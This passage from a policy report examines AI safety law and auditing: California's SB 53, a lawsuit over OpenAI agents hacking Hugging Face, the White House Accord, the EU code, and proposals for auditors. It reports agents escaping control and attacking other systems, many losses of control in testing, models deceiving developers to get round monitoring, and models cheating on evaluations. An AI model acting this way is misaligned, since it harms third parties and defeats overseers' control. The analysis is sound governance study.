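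Developers can also change their frameworks whenever they like. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The wording seems to allow a developer to loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and tell the public four weeks later. Even so, the law requires a written justification, which Google DeepMind and xAI did not give for some of their changes in 2025.

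### Who gets to see what

| What the developer must produce | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | At all times, with a review at least once a year | Everyone |
| Report on a new model, including a summary of risk assessments | By the day of release | Everyone |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
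| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The two confidential kinds of document are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the emergency office will publish a yearly report on incidents that does not name the companies.

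Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so it should still be available to later investigators.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

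### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count as an incident

The first large test of the reporting rule came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This seems odd for a law that names hacking and loss of control among its main concerns, but it follows from the definition. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

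- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

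Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident. The second requires a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been hurt, and applying it takes a lot of judgement. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

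The narrow definition doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. A developer can fail to follow its framework without causing a reportable incident, just as a hospital can break its sepsis protocol without a patient dying.

### What employees may say, and to whom

If the state can't inspect a developer, it needs employees to tell it what is happening there. SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports a concern, and show the reports to directors every quarter.

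In court, an employee has to show only that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to outside assessors. If Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, those conversations would probably fall outside these rules, though California's general whistleblower law might still help him. An engineer at Larkfield who discovers that Heron's monitoring was switched off would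 have better protection if she told the attorney general than if she told an outside assessor working in her office.

### False statements and the maximum penalty

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its framework because it honestly misread it has still broken the duty to comply.

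The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that can be required to have a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, of which $1 million is less than 0.005%.

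The limit applies to each violation, and the law doesn't specify how to count violations. If Larkfield releases three models without a promised test, it has plausibly broken the law three times. Even the maximum fines for a hundred violations would total only 0.5% of $20 billion. The delays under Homewood and colleagues' comprehensive package would cost a frontier developer far more than these fines.

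Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The public cannot sue over a breach of the framework, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, the company treated it as its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Fortune reported both sides of the dispute.

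The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about when the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model, which might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said they were required only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human direction. It called the existing wording ambiguous.

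OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It had concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI had no definitive test for such autonomy and so couldn't be sure. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

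Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI broke its framework whether or not the model was autonomous. OpenAI's reading makes the answer depend on the model's autonomy, which the company measured itself with tools it admits are indirect. An outsider can use the published text to argue about which reading is right but can do very little to check the measurement. A compliance reviewer with access to the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's discussion could examine both, and could also find out whether staff had understood the condition in OpenAI's way before the model was ready for release. OpenAI's interpretation would be far more convincing if the company had written it down in 2025 than if it first appeared with the model.

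OpenAI's reading has some merit. A model that can find a security flaw but loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to carry out a rogue attack, so it makes sense to consider the two abilities together. But if a company may settle an ambiguity in its own favour after the fact, the duty to comply is much weaker. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and there is a good case for reading frameworks the same way.

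The Midas Project could ask the attorney general to investigate, but it couldn't bring a case itself. His office announced an investigation of OpenAI and, later in the year, a lawsuit, but both concerned the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. OpenAI can rewrite the disputed condition if it publishes its reasons. The new wording would apply to its later models but wouldn't settle what the old wording required in February.

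### The attorney general's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco, announcing the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

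The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while telling the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight. It says the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI learned of the break-in only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

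According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported the cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from a trivial slip to something like the July attack.

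The complaint's caption cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow its framework. IBTimes UK describes one claim under each of the older laws. SB 53 could still matter to the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. SB 53's duties also apply in addition to those under other laws. But the state doesn't seem to be seeking SB 53's own penalty of $1 million, since it is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

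Bonta may have had good reasons to choose the older laws. SB 53 binds a company to its published framework, while the complaint refers to "internal policies", which may include rules the public has never seen. Breaking an unpublished rule doesn't in itself breach SB 53, but it can help show that a public assurance was false. The older laws also allow stronger remedies than SB 53, which doesn't provide for the court orders the state wants, requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made through them.

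The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading promise once for each of a million users who relied on it, the total would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In his statement, as reported in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions. He promised to keep working constructively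 with the attorney general.

The complaint describes that cooperation differently, accusing OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports this as an accusation of obstructing the investigation. If the state is right, even an official with a subpoena had trouble getting evidence that an auditor would normally expect on the first day.

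OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Those failures may help OpenAI argue that the danger is hard to control with current methods, but they are less useful against the charge of deception. If Larkfield tells the public that it watches every test when nobody is watching, the statement is false no matter how many competitors have the same problem.

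The state must also address OpenAI's long record of public warnings. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta notes that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He uses this to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI could reply that it did not hide the risk, since it kept warning people about it. Whether that defense succeeds may depend on how specific its assurances were, and on an admission, reported by NPR, that OpenAI had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

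The state has proved none of its allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

### How deception law makes a promise binding

American regulators could enforce some safety promises long before SB 53, even when no law required companies to make them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and most states have a similar law. To prove deception, the FTC must show that something a company said or left out was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and that it mattered to their decisions.

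Privacy policies are the best precedent for holding companies to their own rules. American companies began publishing them largely by choice, and the FTC treated a broken policy as deception. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it tends to settle for a formal order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

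A safety framework could work in the same way. Suppose Larkfield's website says that staff monitor every test of Heron around the clock. Its internal policy requires two people on each shift, but nobody worked the night shift for a month. A regulator would compare the website with the staffing records and ask whether the promise had mattered to customers when they chose Larkfield, which could be hard to establish. A bank that buys Heron for its fraud department may well care about security during testing, but many people who use a chatbot to write emails have never heard of a safety framework. California's law uses a broader test, whether the public was likely to be deceived, which makes the state's task somewhat easier.

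On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. The agency may find nothing to pursue.

States have also used their deception laws against AI companies over their products' effects on users. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, alleging that ChatGPT harmed minors and others, and wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. Like Bonta, Florida alleges a public nuisance. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by November.

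Deception law is seriously limited as a way of enforcing frameworks because it holds a company only to the promises it chose to make, even if they aren't worthwhile. It also tends to work slowly and after the damage is done, because a regulator seldom learns that a promise is false until something has gone wrong.

### Whether liability makes frameworks vaguer

If the state can punish a company for breaking its promises, the company's lawyers will want it to promise less. Larkfield could write that it will not release a model until outside testers have tried for 200 hours to break its filters and failed, or it could write that it will apply appropriate safeguards. The first promise is far more useful to the public, but Larkfield could break it far more easily.

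The false-statement ban could have a similar effect on what companies say outside their frameworks. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ban gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect an honest scientist who turns out to be wrong, but it may not reassure a communications department, which can avoid the risk by declining interviews.

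SB 53 seems to put little pressure on developers to make their promises vague. Suppose Larkfield sees a 10% chance that it will break the 200-hour promise, and a 20% chance that the attorney general would then find out and win. With a penalty of $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of $20,000 (0.1 × 0.2 × $1 million), less than the company would pay its lawyers to argue about the wording. If the penalty were $1 billion, the expected cost would be $20 million, and the vague version would be much more attractive. If a legislature raised the penalty without setting minimum contents for frameworks, developers might therefore comply more often but write vaguer promises.

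The law sets some limits on vagueness. A framework has to address all ten topics, and a developer can be liable for failing to publish a compliant one. A developer that replaces a precise rule with a loose one has to justify the change publicly. Vague reassurance can also be misleading if the developer knows its safeguards are poor.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early decisions California still has to make that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. The report describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. That description is more generous than ARI's. The statute gives officials documents to read and a right to sue, but no express power to inspect a developer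 or to set a minimum level of detail. Some of the report's contributors have since gone to work for the parties concerned, with one writer now at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

So far there is little evidence on whether the law has made frameworks vaguer. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs before it took effect, and Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its promise eight weeks after it did. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53, and it continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company that does this can make ambitious promises in its voluntary policy and legally safer ones in its compliance framework, although deception law may still apply to both. The law may also have prompted some companies to publish or expand a framework, even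 if some of the new text is cautious.

Vague wording protects a company only against claims that depend on its promises. The state's public nuisance claim against OpenAI concerns the danger that the company's testing allegedly created for other people, so the state could have made it even if OpenAI had never published a framework. If courts accept such claims, developers will gain less from keeping their promises vague.

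Legislators could also write some of the duties themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026, three months before the suit, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Under such an amendment, a developer would have to monitor its models even if its own framework didn't require it.

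## Laws and pledges that call for an outside auditor

SB 53 allows a California developer to have no outside assessor, as long as it is honest about that. By the end of 2026, several other arrangements called for one, including a pledge to the White House, an Illinois bill, a European code of practice and a bill in Congress. The assessor's job differs among them. An auditor at Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, might judge whether the company's framework is good enough, whether staff follow it, or only whether the alarms around Heron go off when they should.

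### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge. Before signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had circulated the draft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had helped gather support, according to press reports collected in ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026).

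The National Law Review sets out the Accord's four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. A team inside the company determines whether those controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems they reveal.
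3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

Suppose Larkfield has software that watches for attempts by Heron to reach the internet during training. Every week the internal team plants a fake attempt to test the software. An outside auditor then plants some attempts that the team hadn't thought of, and the software misses a third of them, which Larkfield's directors would want to know.

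But the Accord only requires the auditor to check that Larkfield's controls do what the company intended, so a company with modest controls that work as designed would pass. She doesn't have to ask whether Larkfield should be training Heron behind such software, or whether it follows its published framework.

The Accord also has no rules on who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, which tests to run or what to report. The board committee must make sure the company fixes problems, but the Accord doesn't specify what the committee should do about a serious one. Companies don't have to publish the results either (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*), so Larkfield could truthfully announce that it had completed an independent audit even if the report was damning.

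Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the Accord, suggests that the FTC might be able to enforce it by treating a broken public promise as deception. That might work against a signatory that never appointed an auditor. It would be harder to use against one with weak controls, because signatories promise "robust" controls and nobody has settled who decides what is robust, a question Cato itself raises. The FTC also doesn't seem to be the president's choice of enforcer. Duball notes that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

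Cato also asks how the Accord would apply to a new developer that never signed it, and so has promised nothing, and whether the government will still take action against a company with a clean audit. The Accord leaves both unclear, and Cato fears that this gives the executive branch too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes.

OpenAI has since described its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves unclear how many of them the directors see. On outside auditing, OpenAI cites its November pilots, which cover only some of its monitoring.

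### New York, Illinois and two California bills

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, in most cases within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. An early draft also required an outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement, as California's legislators had done. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills have failed and those that mirror industry practice have become law.

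Both laws cover the period before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code all require developers to plan for the risks of using their own models in-house. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, and an auditor who starts work on release day would miss such a period.

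Illinois is the exception among the states because its frontier safety bill, SB 315, calls for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The legislature passed the bill in 2026, shortly before the federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses. The 2028 start gives auditors time they will need to hire and train people.

A yearly audit suits some subjects better than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between one audit and the next. They divide audits into three levels:

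| What the auditor examines | How quickly the result goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model: dangerous abilities, filters, refusals | Quickly, as models and ways of tricking them change | High |
| The systems around it: access controls, monitoring, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance: who can stop a release, what reaches the board | Slowest | Low |

An annual auditor at Larkfield could usefully find out whether the safety officer really has the power to delay a release. But her test results for Heron might apply to a model that customers no longer use.

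California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have followed its own plan for keeping risks acceptable. Developers could have chosen whether to seek a certificate, and from which body. A certificate would have given them a defence in court if their model injured someone or damaged property.

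SB 813 would have rewarded companies that passed an audit, with no penalty for failing, which might have attracted developers who would resist a compulsory one. But because a certificate would have helped developers so much in court, they would also have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have had a reason to compete for their business. The attorney general's power to withdraw a certifier's designation would have had to outweigh both incentives.

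The 2025 version of AB 1405, a related bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol in a public register before carrying out certain audits, and would let anyone report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state. The register would help customers and officials find out who offers audits, but not how good those auditors are. Developers would still choose their own auditors.

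### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

A signatory to the code writes a safety framework and, at least once a year, assesses whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The company can do both assessments itself, but it must send the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Gomez and colleagues add that a signatory must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages risk. It can assign that job to its own staff, an outside firm or both.

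The code does require signatories to appoint qualified, independent outsiders to test the model, with two exceptions. The first is when the model closely resembles one that the company has already shown to be safe. The second is when the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

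The second exception is realistic, since there are few evaluators and they are busy. It also gives a company that does not want an evaluator a reason to set the qualifications high. The main protection is that the company must explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator or why it chose the one it did. The public sees less, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to manage the risks.

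Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. California can seek at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

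A bad evaluation doesn't automatically trigger a fine. However, outside evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the company's own report on the model, subject to confidentiality, so an authority that can restrict the model can read them. Similarly, when INPO, the nuclear operators' own inspectorate, criticized Peach Bottom, its criticism had the most effect when the regulator was about to see it. The Commission's power to appoint experts also matters, because the developer doesn't choose them. After four months, it is still unclear how often the Commission will use that power.

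### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US federal proposal is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Its definition of a catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53, including the list of crimes that a model might commit.

The bill's duties increase with a company's size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, a "large" developer has at least $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which roughly five companies would reach. The spending test covers companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little, which a revenue test alone would miss.

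According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary by Amuse on X, the bill would require every large developer to have an annual independent audit of whether it complies with its framework. A very large developer would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework, followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, including the risk from using models inside the company.

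That is an adequacy review, which no American developer is now legally required to undergo. Larkfield could pass its compliance audit and the verification organisation could still judge its "significantly" threshold too loose.

The Commerce Department would license the verification organisations, under rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's audit office would report each year on whether there were enough of them. But the developer would still hire its own assessor. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and a company that didn't comply could face civil or criminal penalties. A finding that a framework is mediocre would seldom be enough to establish such a risk.

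The bill lapses in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all voted to override, they might need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

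### Examiners who work for the government

Some proposals don't rely on private auditors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 document that names no author, would place a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still in development. The document compares them with the federal staff who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and with the Pentagon officials who work inside weapons factories. Their work would cover only national security, not business decisions or content moderation.

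Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies, rather than the company, would write the standard. Within six months, they would publish a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards for each. The proposal bases this scale on the government's categories for nuclear hazards and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Six months looks optimistic. Officials can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, but nobody has a comparable measure of a model's ability to help an amateur make a weapon.

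The proposal is strong on access and independence but much vaguer about consequences. Its part on military and intelligence uses of AI includes civil liability for companies that knowingly hide serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs. If an examiner decided Heron's safeguards were too weak for its hazard level, it isn't clear that she could stop Larkfield from releasing Heron.

Some members of Congress support requiring outside review. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters couldn't establish what "reasonable" would mean. In the House, Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and considers outside audits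 insufficient on their own. ARI's August plan (2026) would start with government examiners and let accredited private firms assist only once the audit market is strong enough to resist capture by AI companies.

The table compares five of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the outsider checks | Who chooses the outsider | What the public sees | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
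| White House Accord | Whether controls work as the company intends | The company | Nothing required | The board committee ensures a fix; no penalty |
| RAISE Act | No outside check required | The company, if it wants one | The framework | Penalties for breaking the law, but none for a bad audit as such |
| EU code | The model; the company assesses its own framework | The company, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | Summaries, where needed | The Commission can investigate, fine or restrict |
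| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compliance; at very large developers, also adequacy | Very large developers retain a licensed assessor | The framework and reports on models | Suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
| Federal examiners (proposal) | Safeguards, against a government scale | The government | The hazard scale | Unclear |

None of the first four clearly takes the auditor's fee out of the developer's hands, as the trial in Gujarat did.

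### The case for letting developers choose their auditor

Cato mainly argues that licensing auditors creates its own problems. A government that decides who may audit can be slow, favour established firms and set its requirements just before the technology changes. Under the Accord, a developer can hire whoever understands its systems best. Cato adds that if something later goes wrong, the audit will help courts distinguish a reckless company from an unlucky one.

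Amuse on X raises the concern that a shortage of licensed assessors could cause a bottleneck. If, hypothetically, only three firms held licences and each had a nine-month waiting list, a large company could book years ahead while a new one ran out of money. The bill calls for a yearly report on the market for assessors because of this risk, but a report doesn't increase the number of assessors.

Auditors are scarce. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that companies own almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. An independent evaluator therefore competes with developers for staff and often depends on them for data and computing. Governments would have the same trouble recruiting examiners. Those examiners would also spend years among the people they examined, so Lilian Edwards's warning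 about cultural capture would apply to them too.

### The case against

Outside audits may be unreliable when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in Gujarat did this, and the auditors passed many that should have failed. More than twenty advocacy and research groups draw a similar conclusion about technology companies in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They want audits to be mandatory and independent, with the government setting the standards, because companies decide what to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

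A developer can benefit from choosing its own auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three competent assessors may disagree about whether a threshold based on "significant" help is good enough, and each has an independent 50% chance of approving Larkfield's framework. If a regulator picks one at random, Larkfield has a 50% chance of passing. If Larkfield can ask all three for their views before hiring one, it fails only when all three would reject the framework, so its chance of passing rises to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). The real gain would be smaller, since competent assessors would agree more often than this example assumes. But assessors will differ more when the standard is vaguer, which increases the developer's advantage from choosing.

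Licences don't solve this problem. Gujarat's auditors needed certificates, and their reports were still unreliable. Cato's objection to licences doesn't justify letting developers choose their auditors, because a regulator could let any competent organisation qualify and still decide which of them audits Larkfield. Larkfield should be able to object to a particular auditor on security grounds. But with only a handful of qualified organisations, the regulator would have few to choose from.

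Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes two industry leaders' proposals for other ways to choose an outside reviewer. Elon Musk wants competitors to review one another's models before release. Rivals have the skills and computing power, but they also have a reason to delay a competitor and learn its secrets. Peer review worked for nuclear operators, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly because they hardly competed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Companies would then no longer choose their own reviewers, but the body's independence would depend on who funded and governed it.

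### Who will write the technical standards

Any auditor will need a standard to audit against. Accountants have agreed rules for recording a sale, but assessors of Heron have none for how hard to try to bring out its best performance, or for how many of its escape attempts a monitor should catch. Test results can also mislead. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber ability.

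On 12 October the institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. AISI is well placed to help because it has tested models from several rival companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was evaluating the latest generation that month, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

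AISI's access to models is not assured, because it depends on voluntary agreements. In September the institute disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The White House also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. One of AISI's own routine cyber tests also went wrong when AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A standard for safe testing would therefore have to bind testers as well as developers.

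Working with industry would give AISI the developers' expertise, but the developers have a stake in what the standard requires because they will have to meet it. The Institute of Medicine's limit on committee members with conflicts of interest would be hard to apply because so many of the experts work for the companies. AISI could more easily adopt another of the Institute's rules and explain in writing why it accepted or rejected each company's comments.

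On 16 October, American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. The agencies also define a near miss. If developers adopted these definitions, an auditor could compare incidents across companies, which is impossible while each company decides for itself what to count.

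The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices recommend having independent external auditors assess a company's controls, monitoring and incident detection. Senior leadership is left to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before training starts or resumes. An auditor who finds that Larkfield's monitor misses one planted escape in ten can therefore report the figure, but she still has no agreed standard for judging whether Larkfield has failed.
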